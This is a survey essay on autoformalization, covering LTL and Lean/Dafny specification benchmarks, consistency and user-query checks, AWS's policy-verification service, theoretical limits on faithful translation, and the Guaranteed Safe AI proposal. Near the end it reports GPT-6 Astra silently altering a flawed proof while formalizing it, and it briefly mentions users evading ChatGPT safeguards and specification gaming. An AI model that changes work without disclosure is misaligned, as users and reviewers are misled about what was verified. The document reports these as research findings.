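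Errors in temporal formulas are hard to see, because a misplaced operator changes the meaning of everything inside it. *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a language model to translate an English sentence into an LTL formula and to list which phrases of the sentence match which pieces of the formula. The program queries the model several times and shows the most frequent version of each piece, with the alternatives in a menu. The user can add, change or delete pieces, and the model then translates the sentence again with the corrected pieces in its prompt.

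In one example, the first translation of "whenever a holds, b holds as well" was `G (a & b)`, which means that a and b both hold at every step. The user changed the translation of "b holds as well" to `-> b`, and the next full translation was `G (a -> b)`, as intended.

The method also helps with ambiguity. "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps" became `G (a -> X X b)`, which requires b exactly two steps later. The expert who wrote the sentence meant `G (a -> (b | X b))`, which requires b immediately or one step later. Another reader might think b must hold at both of the next two steps. Users can see such a choice in the list, but only if they can read the notation.

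Cosler and colleagues asked five experts for sentences they expected to be difficult, and received 36. Codex translated 16 of them (44.4%) as intended on the first attempt and 31 (86.1%) after at most three rounds of corrections. The researchers seem to have made the corrections themselves, with the experts' formulas as the target, so the higher figure does not show how well an engineer would do with only the English sentence and an idea of what it should mean.

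Fine-tuning was the main alternative at the time. In *NL2TL*, Chen, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) used language models and human annotators to produce 28,000 pairs of sentences and formulas. Before training, they replaced the specific conditions in each pair with placeholders so that the model would learn logical patterns common to many fields.

### Benchmark results

*VERINA* contains 189 programming tasks. For the specification task, a model receives an English description and the function's name and types, and must write a precondition and a postcondition in Lean. The best model in 2025, OpenAI's o3, wrote a specification on its first attempt that was neither too strict nor too loose for 52.3% of the tasks, as far as proofs and tests could show. Postconditions were harder to write than preconditions. Showing the models a correct program as well as the description helped little and sometimes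 made the results worse.

Ye and colleagues rewrote short or ambiguous descriptions by hand, and half of the final descriptions are at least 110 words long. The score therefore measures translation after people have decided much of what the requirement means.

*CLEVER* has 161 tasks adapted from HumanEval. A model must write a Lean specification from the English description and then prove it equivalent to a hidden reference. In the original 2025 tests, between 71% and 87% of the specifications compiled, but the models proved equivalence for at most 1.9%. The other specifications may still have been correct, because the models had only ten minutes for the whole task and were poor at proofs.

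*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) repeated the test with agents that could search Lean's library and compile their drafts. Every specification compiled. A fresh run of the same model then tried to prove the specification equivalent to the reference. If this was impossible, it had to identify which one was wrong, or whether both were defensible readings of the English. The table counts a specification as valid if the model found no fault in it. It combines three runs for Claude and two for each of the other agents.

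| Agent | Valid, all 161 tasks | Proved equivalent, all 161 | Valid, 80 sound references | Proved equivalent, 80 sound references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 41.6% | 97.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.2% | 37.3% | 91.3% | 72.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.0% | 28.6% | 78.8% | 55.0% |

The gap over all 161 tasks is large mainly because 80 of the references were faulty, as the benchmark's developers agreed after reviewing each case. One more task had a faulty helper definition. The last two columns are more informative because they exclude these 81 tasks. Equivalence to a sound reference is strong evidence that a specification is right, so the last column is close to a minimum for the share of good specifications. The models' verdicts on their own work are probably too favorable, and Sosso and colleagues inspected them systematically only for Claude. On this evidence, Claude eventually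 wrote a good specification for between 81% and 98% of the tasks with sound references. With one attempt and minimal instructions, the range was 73% to 88%.

Ambiguous task descriptions account for much of the remaining gap. For 13 tasks with sound references, the agents wrote specifications that were defensible but never equivalent to the reference. When Claude classified its mismatches, about half concerned inputs at the edge of what the description covers, such as an empty list or a negative number. Others concerned the output, such as whether its elements had to be in a particular order. One task requires dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy but does not specify whether a month can have a single digit.

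Sosso and colleagues also asked Claude to write a specification for every admissible reading of a task, up to four per task. On 105 tasks where an earlier run had not matched the hidden reference, this produced a match for only 11. Most of the 105 tasks had faulty references, which a good specification should not match. Among the 24 with sound references, it produced a match for nine. Listing readings can therefore help, but someone still has to choose between them, and in practice there is no hidden reference to compare them with.

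Claude's own errors were mostly missing constraints, as in the first sorting specification. The number of faulty specifications fell from ten to two when Claude was given written guidelines, but it also received sample inputs and outputs in that run, which could explain part of the improvement. The people who wrote the references had more trouble with Lean itself. In 15 references they wrote "and" where they needed "if … then", as nl2spec did in `G (a & b)`.

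*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tests whether a model can write a program and proof that satisfy a given formal specification, so its scores don't measure how well the model writes specifications. GPT-5 succeeded on 76.4% of 157 tasks taken from *VERINA* when it worked in Dafny, and on 30.7% when it worked in Verus. With the English description added to the specification, six of the nine models did slightly worse in Dafny and three did slightly better.

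Agents have become much better at proving programs correct since 2025, when o3 proved only 4.9% of the programs in *VERINA* correct. The 2026 agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote and verified programs for about 90% of the *CLEVER* tasks that had sound specifications and no other defects. They also verified programs against faulty reference specifications in about a fifth of all the tasks.

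## Checking a specification against code, tests and people

People can test a specification on particular inputs and outputs, even before the program exists. Such a test can expose a wrong specification without any proof, but someone has to know which output the author wanted.

### Soundness and completeness

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, recommends two measures for specifications that language models write. A specification is sound if it accepts correct behaviour, and complete if it rejects wrong behaviour. One of his examples is a function that returns the elements two lists have in common. GPT-4 wrote a Dafny postcondition for it that expert reviewers labelled "strong". With some names and notation changed, it is:

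```dafny
ensures forall v :: v in common ==> v in a[..] && v in b[..]
ensures forall p, q :: 0 <= p < q < |common| ==> common[p] != common[q]
```

The first line requires every element of the output to occur in both lists, and the second forbids repetitions. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct output is [2, 3]. To estimate completeness, one replaces this output with wrong ones and counts how many the specification rejects. The last column is for a corrected version that uses `<==>` ("if and only if") in the first line instead of `==>` ("implies").

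| Output | Fault | With `==>` | With `<==>` |
|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 3] | none | accepted | accepted |
| [2, 3, 4] | extra element | rejected | rejected |
| [2, 2, 3] | repetition | rejected | rejected |
| [2] | missing element | accepted | rejected |
| [] | everything missing | accepted | rejected |

Both versions accept the correct output, so they are sound as far as this test can show. GPT-4's version rejects two of the four altered outputs, which gives an estimated completeness of 50%, while the corrected version rejects all four.

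The estimate depends on the choice of alterations. With only [2, 3, 4] and [2, 2, 3], GPT-4's version would have scored 100%. An alteration can also produce another correct output, which a specification should accept. For example, [3, 2] is also correct if the order doesn't matter. Soundness also depends on the choice of tests. A specification that also required increasing order would pass this test, and only a test with a correct output that is not in increasing order, such as [3, 2], would show that it was too strict.

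Another method is to alter the program, as Endres and colleagues did when they counted how many faulty programs each postcondition caught. A program that skips the last element of the first list returns [2] here, and GPT-4's postcondition accepts it. Faulty programs can resemble real mistakes more closely than altered outputs do, but making them requires an existing program. Exposing the fault also requires suitable inputs, since the program that skips the last element still returns the correct elements for [2, 3, 1].

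A computer can run a Python assertion on each test, but it can't run a Dafny specification that makes a claim about all integers. In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, Lahiri (2024) proposed testing these specifications symbolically. The method found the weakness in the common-elements specification, along with three wrong labels and two inconsistent specifications that human labellers had missed. Lahiri acknowledged that verifiers still have trouble with recursive definitions.

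Developers also have to decide where the tests come from. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) splits the English description into individual requirements and has a language model generate test inputs for each, especially boundary values. Some tests are correct input–output pairs, some have inputs the precondition should reject, and some have wrong outputs. The paper warns against deriving the specification from existing code, because the specification would then reproduce the code's bugs.

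Some researchers use the two terms the other way round. Ye and colleagues, in *VERINA*, call a specification sound if it accepts only correct programs, which is what Lahiri calls complete. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) does the same. "Sound but incomplete" can therefore mean that a specification is too loose or that it is too strict.

### What VERINA and CLEVER require

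Both benchmarks compare a model's specification with one that people wrote. In *VERINA*, the model's precondition and postcondition must each be equivalent to the reference. Ye and colleagues first have language models try to prove the implications in both directions. If the proofs fail, a program checks the implications on test cases. A typical task has five correct test cases and 12 altered ones.

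For the earlier task of removing the element at position 2 from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], the altered outputs are [1, 2, 4], [2, 2, 4, 5] and [1, 2, 4, 4]. Each violates exactly one of the three clauses in the reference postcondition, so the tests can show which clause a model left out.

Errors in a precondition have the opposite effect. A correct precondition might require the position k to be smaller than the array's length. If a model writes "length minus 1" instead, the precondition is stricter but the specification as a whole is looser, because a program that fails on the last element now satisfies it. If the model writes "length plus 1", the program must also handle k = 5 in an array whose last position is 4, and correct programs may fail.

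When a specification passes every test but has no proof, Ye and colleagues label the result "might hold" and count it as a success. They label the result "unknown" and report the score as a range when neither the prover nor the tests give an answer. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) similarly distinguishes a specification that failed a check from one that a program could not check, for instance because the program ran out of time.

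The score also depends on the denominator. *Eliciting Specifications* (2026), which studies whether clarifying questions lead to better specifications, applies *VERINA*'s checks and reports success rates both for all tasks and for only the specifications that compile. If 100 of 189 specifications compile and 80 of those pass, the two rates are 42% and 80%. Only the rate for all tasks measures how often a user would get a usable result.

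*CLEVER* accepts a model's specification only with a proof that it is equivalent to the hidden reference specification, because tests cover only some inputs. To complete the task, the model must also write a program and prove that it satisfies the reference. If the program only had to satisfy the model's own specification, a model could write a weak specification and a useless program that meets it.

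Thakur and colleagues also wrote the references so that a model could not copy a program from them. Their specification of the Fibonacci numbers, for example, defines a relation between n and the nth number, which Lean cannot run as a program, rather than giving the usual recursive calculation. People spent an average of 25 minutes writing each reference and another 15 reviewing it. About half of the references still turned out to be faulty, and a specification proved equivalent to a faulty reference has the same fault.

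### Consistency between code, description and specification

Outside a benchmark there is usually no reference. Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Clover*, therefore compare three things that a project may already have: the code, its formal specification and a description in English. Dafny checks that the code meets the specification. For five other checks, GPT-4 sees one of the three and reconstructs another from it, and the program compares the result with the original:

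- It compares reconstructed code with the original code by running both on five inputs.
- It compares specifications by having Dafny prove them equivalent.
- It compares English descriptions by asking GPT-4 whether they describe the same behaviour.

The code passes only if all six checks succeed. Sun and colleagues tested the method on 60 textbook programs and four faulty variants of each. With up to ten attempts at each check, it accepted 52 of the 60 correct programs and none of the 240 faulty ones. On 33 programs from another collection, it rejected nine, six of which turned out to be wrong.

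In one set of variants, Sun and colleagues weakened only the specification. Dafny still verified all 60 programs, because a program that meets a specification also meets any weaker one. Reconstructing the code from the weakened specification exposed only 16 of the 60, probably because GPT-4 often guessed the usual program from a partial specification. Reconstructing the specification from the English description exposed all 60. When Sun and colleagues weakened both the specification and the description, no single check exposed more than 43 variants, but the six checks together exposed them all.

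They did not test variants in which all three parts contain the same mistake, because they considered such a variant either nonsense or a correct program for a different task. This is true if the only goal is consistency, but a correct program for a different task doesn't help a user who wanted the original one.

In the earlier example, a user asks to remove duplicates from a list and wants every repeated number to disappear. If the model writes the description "keep one copy of each number", and then a matching specification and program, all six checks can succeed despite the misreading. Using the user's own words as the description may not help, because a model that misreads "remove duplicates" once is likely to misread it each time. As with judges that share their errors, adding more checks by the same model may catch few mistakes. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a description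 precise enough to determine a single output for every input, but a user may not notice when a description is less precise than that.

### Asking the user

Users who cannot read a specification can often say whether a particular output is right. TiCoder, which Lahiri and colleagues developed, has a language model write several candidate programs and tests. It then looks for tests on which the candidates disagree and asks the user whether the output is right. The user can answer "yes", "no" or "undefined", and TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the answer.

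In one example, the request is "Find the shared elements from two lists." TiCoder has the user confirm or reject [2, 2] as the output for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3]. A user who rejects it wants each shared element only once. If each answer eliminated half of the candidates, three questions would be enough to choose among eight.

Lahiri reports that in a study of 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgments about generated code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small, used benchmark problems, and came from the group that built TiCoder. Lahiri also notes that generating enough candidates to find the important disagreements takes a lot of computation for large programs.

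*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) applies the same idea to specifications. A tool finds a case that satisfies one of two candidate specifications but not the other, and the user decides whether the case should be allowed. In one example, the candidates differ only when a program inserts an empty value (`null`) into a data structure. A user may never have thought about this case but can probably answer a question about it. But in the experiments, a program that knew the correct specification answered the questions, so the results don't show how often people would answer correctly.

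These methods can only produce questions about differences between the candidates. If every candidate for the common-elements function used `==>`, they would all allow the empty list, and comparing them would not reveal the problem. Tests with altered outputs can catch some of these shared errors because they do not require the candidates to differ.

VERIMED, the system in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), formalizes each medical device requirement several times. If the versions are not equivalent, the requirement's wording may be ambiguous, and the developers can clarify it before anyone writes code.

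People can also check a specification by reading a summary of everything it allows, rather than single cases. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents a tool that produces such summaries for access policies, which determine who may use which files or services. A language model simplifies an exact description of the permitted requests, and the tool measures how closely the simplified version matches the policy. If the match is too poor, the tool shows the user the exact description instead. In the paper's user study, the tool raised accuracy on the hardest part of reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93%.

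### Amazon's checks of policy documents

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that applies autoformalization to company policies. An airline might use it to check whether a chatbot's answers about refunds follow from its refund policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how it works. A language model first translates the policy into logical rules, which the customer can inspect, test and correct. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. A solver then checks whether the conclusion follows from the rules and the premises.

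The solver also compares the three translations, and the confidence in a translated claim is the share of them that imply it without contradicting its premises. By default all three must do so, or the service reports that the translation is ambiguous. If they agree, the answer can be valid (it follows from the policy), invalid (it contradicts the policy) or "satisfiable" (it could be true or false, depending on missing facts).

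In one example, a park charges $50, or $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get a 40% discount, but pay a $10 processing fee when they use it. Visitors can pay part of the price with credits that cost $0.60 per dollar of value, but the discount is then limited to 25%. Tax adds 10%. A senior with $35.40 asks whether this is enough in the low season, and a chatbot says no. This is right if the senior uses no credits, because the total is $35.75, but wrong if the senior uses $15 of credits, which cost $9 and lower the total to about $35.34. The service labelled the chatbot's answer "satisfiable" and showed both cases, while two Claude models judged it valid.

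### What the 99% figure measures

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs". AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the figure. Neither announcement seems to define accuracy, but the number matches what the researchers call soundness. An earlier version of their paper, by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), appeared nine days before the first announcement and reports soundness above 99%. They define it as

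soundness = 1 − (faulty answers approved as valid) / (all answers checked).

This definition differs from Lahiri's and from Ye and colleagues'. The denominator includes every answer the service did not approve, so a service that never approved anything would have a soundness of 100%.

The main test used 563 question-answer pairs about policy documents, each checked three times, giving 1,689 decisions. Of these, 1,131 concerned correct answers and 558 faulty ones. Nobody had corrected the translated policies. In the table, accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right.

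| Method | Correct answers approved | Faulty answers approved | Soundness | Accuracy | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three translations that must agree | 169 (14.9%) | 10 | 99.4% | 42.4% | 5.6% |
| One translation | 317 (28.0%) | 27 | 98.4% | 50.2% | 7.8% |
| Three language model judges that must agree | 366 (32.4%) | 30 | 98.2% | 52.9% | 7.6% |
| Approve nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% | 33.0% | – |

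With the default setting, the service approved only about one in seven correct answers, and about one in 18 of its approvals was wrong. Requiring three translations to agree cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut correct approvals almost in half. Most of the drop in wrong approvals came from approving fewer answers overall. If the share of wrong approvals had stayed at 7.8%, the lower number of approvals alone would have reduced the wrong ones to about 14.

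An and colleagues defend the measure by saying that their customers want to know how often a request leads to a wrong approval. That is reasonable, but the measure also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If only 1% of a chatbot's answers were wrong, a service that approved everything would have a soundness of 99%.

They also argue that an unapproved answer is not a failure, because the chatbot can revise it or pass the question to a person. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. The service itself judged these revised answers, and repeated attempts give it more chances to approve a faulty one. In a separate experiment with up to ten rounds, the service's soundness was 89.9% according to three language models that judged the final answers. These judges often reject correct answers, so the true figure is probably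 higher, but applying the 99% figure to revised answers would require a new test.

Correcting the translated policy helps more clearly. One airline's policy gives no refund to passengers who did not take a flight that operated, but lists exceptions elsewhere, such as for passengers the airline refused to board. The automatic translation made the general rule absolute, so it contradicted the exceptions. After several hours of human corrections, the service approved 20 of 44 correct answers, up from 11, and none of 18 faulty ones, down from two. About a third of these tests were not used to make the corrections. AWS also acknowledges in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) that the results depend on how well the customer defines the policy.

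No outside group seems to have published a test of the service, and the data for the main test are not public. An and colleagues produced most of the faulty answers by altering correct ones mechanically, for example by removing a condition. They acknowledge that a chatbot's own mistakes may differ.

*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) provides some related evidence on whether agreement between translations indicates faithfulness. It studies translations that are wrong but lead a solver to the expected verdict. For instance, if a translator reverses "greater than" in a problem, both versions may have a solution, so the solver's verdict does not expose the mistake. The researchers measured how well several methods separate these translations from ones equivalent to a reference, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The solver's verdict scored 0.5, a vote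 among five translations scored 0.863, and a model they trained for the task scored 0.961. Agreement is therefore useful evidence, but it misses some errors. Several of the researchers work at AWS, but they did not test the service itself.

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, work on a similar kind of text, Texas statutes on transportation and on parks and wildlife. Their program formalizes a provision, translates the result back into English, formalizes that English, and checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent. Because the second formal version comes from the back-translation rather than the statute, a mistake in the first translation will pass the check if the next two steps are accurate. Singh and colleagues included a round-trip method like this in a smaller comparison, where it scored 0.578, only slightly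 better than chance.

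## Whether faithfulness can be guaranteed in principle

Newer translators make fewer mistakes, and a combination of checks catches many of those that remain. But if either of two arguments is right, one about intentions and one about computation, such improvements can never guarantee that a translation is faithful.

### The regress argument

An equivalence check compares two formal statements, so using one to compare a formal statement with an intention would require someone to formalize the intention first. That second formalization could also be unfaithful, and checking it mechanically would require a third, and so on without end.

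Min and colleagues note that there is no sound automatic way to compare a formal statement with its informal source, so evaluators rely on formal versions that people wrote, and those contain errors too. In PutnamBench, for example, people have found and fixed at least 58 errors among 672 Lean statements since November 2024.

The argument is correct, but it shows only that every chain of mechanical checks has to end with a person who judges whether something formal means what its author intended. That judgment can still be reliable. Nobody who knows Lean doubts that `Nat.Prime 5` means that 5 is prime. If a definition is too complicated to judge directly, people can prove that it has familiar properties that only the intended object has, and judge those instead. Mathlib's theorems about the zeta function make this possible for its definition of that function.

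### A theorem about ambiguity

Bastounis and colleagues published the argument about computation as a theorem, with their study of the Navier–Stokes proof. They imagine a textbook author who lists all polynomials with whole-number coefficients in the variables n, x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>k</sub>. The author picks one, p, and defines N as the least natural number n for which p(n, x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>k</sub>) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>k</sub>. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

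The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if N does. If p is 2x<sub>1</sub> − n, there is a solution for n = 0 and none for n = 1, so N = 1 and r = 1/2. If p is x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − n, every n has the solution x<sub>1</sub> = n, x<sub>2</sub> = 0, so N does not exist. Bastounis and colleagues hold that the remark then has no faithful translation and that a translator should decline to give one. But Lean accepts this version, adapted from theirs:

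```lean
noncomputable def N : ℕ := sInf {n : ℕ | ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ n}
noncomputable def r : ℚ := 1 / (N + 1)
theorem square : (r + 1) ^ 2 = r ^ 2 + 2 * r + 1 := by ring
```

The set is empty, so `sInf` returns its default value 0, and r becomes 1.

To avoid this mistake for every polynomial, a translator would have to decide whether N exists. No program can do this if there are nine or more variables besides n, because polynomial equations can encode computations. For every program there is a polynomial p such that p(n, x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>9</sub>) = 0 has a solution exactly when the program halts on input n. N then exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input.

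Deciding whether a program halts on every input is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program halts on a given input. A device that solved the halting problem could be used to test the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on. This search would eventually find an input on which the program runs forever, if there is one, but otherwise it would never end.

The Solvability Complexity Index ranks problems by how many nested limits their solution requires. The halting problem requires one limit, in which the running time grows. One runs the program and guesses "it runs forever", then switches to "it halts" if the program halts. The guess is eventually right, but an observer may never know that it is final. Finding out whether a program runs forever on at least one input requires a second limit. One first considers only inputs up to a bound and lets the running time grow until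 the guess about them settles, then lets the bound grow.

| Question about a program | Nested limits required |
|---|---|
| Does it halt on input 5? | 1 |
| Is there an input on which it runs forever? | 2 |
| Is there an a such that, for every b, it halts on the pair (a, b)? | 3 |

Bastounis and colleagues construct a version of the textbook example for every level from 2 upwards by adding more alternations of "for every" and "there is" to the definition of N. No single finite number of limits is enough for all these versions. When they write that faithful autoformalization is harder than any computational problem, they mean any problem that a finite number of limits can solve.

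### What the theorem implies for real translators

The theorem has two premises that matter in practice. One is that a text that refers to something nonexistent has no faithful translation. The other is that the translator must always answer, either with a faithful translation or with a statement that none is possible.

The premise about nonexistent objects is doubtful, because a translation can make the author's assumption explicit:

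```lean
theorem square' : ∃ n : ℕ,
    IsLeast {m : ℕ | ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ m} n ∧
    ∀ r : ℚ, r = 1 / (n + 1) → (r + 1) ^ 2 = r ^ 2 + 2 * r + 1 := by
  sorry
```

This claims that N exists and that the equation holds for it. The claim is false here, but a faithful translation of a mistaken text can be false. A translator can write the same kind of statement for any polynomial without knowing whether N exists, just as it can state the Collatz conjecture without knowing whether the conjecture is true. If the author assumed that N exists rather than asserting it, the translator can make N's existence a hypothesis, which a reader will also see. A translator that has to supply a complete proof does need to know whether N exists, but that difficulty comes from the older result that no program can settle every mathematical question.

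The other premise fails for any translator that may answer "I don't know". Such a translator could wait to define N until Lean has accepted a proof that the set is not empty. It would never make this mistake, but it would decline some texts that have a faithful translation, including some where N exists but Lean's axioms cannot prove it. Bastounis and colleagues accept that a trustworthy translator must often answer "I don't know". They also argue that current systems, which guess until Lean accepts something, are "doomed to mistranslate". That is a fair criticism of a loop that tests only whether the code compiles, but a loop that also requires a proof that N exists would avoid this mistake.

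Asking the author helps with ordinary ambiguity, because an author who writes an integral sign knows which integral it stands for. It would not help in the textbook example, where the author's meaning is clear and the only thing missing is a mathematical fact, whether N exists, which the author may not know either. The theorem therefore does not explain why ordinary ambiguity is hard for translators. Even a device that solved every problem in the hierarchy could not find out which integral an author meant.

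The theorem is also a worst-case result, which rules out a method that works for all polynomials but does not show how often real texts contain such a problem. Mathematicians usually show that a least number exists before they use it. Lean's users face a similar limit, because no program can decide in general whether a recursive function terminates, and Lean by default rejects a recursive function without a proof that it does. Users can nearly always supply that proof for the functions they need.

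The same caution applies to Young's claim in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that attempts to specify correct behavior face fundamental limits. Young argues in part that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance. But the solvers behind tools such as Dafny routinely handle large instances of NP-complete problems.

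### Reducing what people have to read

People who rely on formal proofs can answer both arguments by accepting that faithfulness isn't guaranteed. Min and colleagues note that difficult proofs are hard to read in any language, and that mechanical checking lets collaborators trust each other's work without inspecting every detail. To find out whether a theorem is true, a person has to read only its formal statement and the definitions it uses. For Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, that means reading a short statement about whole numbers instead of 13 million lines of Lean. Other checks, such as testing the statement's consequences, can catch some of the errors that readers miss.

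This reply covers theorems but not written arguments. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true, but the Lean proof does not support the original argument.

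De Toffoli and Duede argue in *After Math* (2026) that a formally certified answer does not fully solve a mathematical problem, because mathematicians also need a proof they can understand and use. On that view, checking only the statement leaves out much of what mathematicians want. It is still a good way to answer the narrower question of whether a particular claim is true.

Checking formal statements by reading them can take too much work when there are many of them. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Other AI systems did most of the faithfulness checking. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who then looked at the code. Jack McCarthy reported that he could not find one target statement in a particular book without a fatal error, although Meta had counted 56% of that book's target statements as formalized.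 These were spot checks rather than a systematic audit. Reading all 45,000 declarations in the library at five minutes each would take 3,750 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

Someone who needs only one theorem can skip most of such a library, but has to check every definition the theorem depends on, directly or through other definitions. Bastounis and colleagues warn that a single mistranslated statement in Mathlib could invalidate everything built on it, though the danger comes mainly from wrong definitions, not from mistranslated theorems whose proofs Lean has checked. In a new field, few people may be able to judge the definitions.

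Software specifications can be even harder to read, because some are almost as complicated as the program itself. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* hypothesizes that verifying a system is merely expensive once it has a good specification. Verification has succeeded for compilers and operating system kernels, among others, but the article describes systems that are naturally easy to specify as a tiny and unrepresentative niche. Agents now prove many small programs correct, so the effort of writing proofs is a weaker objection to verification than it was, and the lack of specifications matters more.

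### Formal specifications for AI systems

Some researchers want to use formal specifications to make AI systems follow human intentions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a bound on the probability that it fails to.

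Their main argument is that testing cannot rule out failures that the testers did not find. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safety measures within a day. They compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later reduced the rate to under 0.4% per decade. People would not have to understand the AI system or the proof, because a program of a few hundred lines can check the proof.

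Much of the automated reasoning would come from a loop that co-author Christian Szegedy proposed in 2020, in which a translator and a prover improve together. In the 2024 version, a statement counts as a correct translation if it has a proof and helps prove other statements as its informal counterpart does. This is a better filter than provability alone because it would reject, for example, the extreme value theorem with swapped quantifiers, from which nothing interesting follows. But the filter depends on mathematical results being used to prove one another. A requirement such as "do not deceive the user" has no comparable role in proving other requirements, so the method would not show whether the safety specification was faithful, even if it produced an excellent verifier.

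Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that writing specifications is difficult. To specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, for example, developers would have to define harm, but people disagree about what counts as harm, and whether advice causes it depends on many facts about the world. Developers could use a measurable substitute, but a system that optimizes for the substitute may satisfy it and still cause harm. Aristotle did something similar when it solved the easier version of Erdős problem 124, but an AI system acting in the world could do damage before anyone compared the substitute with the intended requirement.

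They rank specifications from level 0 (none) to level 7 (everything that people might want in every context). Autoformalization would mostly help at level 5, where AI systems write the parts of a specification and people audit every part. At level 4, the specification is a logical formula, but neural networks determine what some of its terms refer to. The formula could then be easy to read even though the meaning of a term such as "harm" depended on a network that nobody can interpret.

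Critics also doubt that an accurate enough world model can be built. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that we have nothing like complete symbolic rules for physics, chemistry and biology, and that no system could collect accurate enough data about its surroundings. Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it may predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Engineers can also monitor the system and switch to a safer backup when observations contradict the model.

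That is a reasonable reply for many technical systems, and Dalrymple and colleagues show how to include a model's errors in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. With ε = 0.1%, this is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. But the formula does not cover a faulty specification. If the specification permits something harmful, the harm can occur even if the model is right at every step.

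Social concepts are the hardest case for the proposal. A commenter on Ammann's post asks how anyone would specify that an AI system must not exploit human psychology, or build a cautious model of how people react. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest considering a set of possible human behaviors and requiring safety for each. If the set includes everything a person might do, hardly any advice will pass, since someone could misuse almost anything, but if the set is smaller, someone has to justify what it leaves out.

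A specification does not have to match the intention exactly, though, because a stricter one also ensures it, just as a proof of a stronger theorem also proves the original. Dalrymple and colleagues give examples where this seems feasible, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The synthesizer could still be useful if it also refused some harmless sequences. They also note that engineers can sometimes specify the safety of a whole vehicle without defining what its object detector should recognize. For harm or manipulation, however, developers would have to know that their strict condition excludes every case people care about, and that requires much of a definition of harm or manipulation, which they lack.

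Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what a system should optimize. This is true of many training methods, but it doesn't make a proof about a doubtful specification more informative. Their more promising reply is that AI systems can propose specifications, criticize them and find cases where two candidate specifications give different results. People can then judge those cases, as they do with the tools for clarifying software requirements.

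Opinions about the proposal still differ widely. Of two further commenters on Ammann's post, one dismisses the idea of specifying and verifying non-trivial safety properties as "risible", while the other thinks enough of the plan can be salvaged to be useful, particularly for software security. The evidence so far favors the narrower plan. Security requirements are often precise, for example that nobody can log in without valid credentials, and engineers can correct them when they find an exception. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide on the general safety criteria through collective deliberation. People who agree on the wording of such a criterion may still mean different things by it, so a translator can't settle its meaning by asking a single author, as they could with a theorem.
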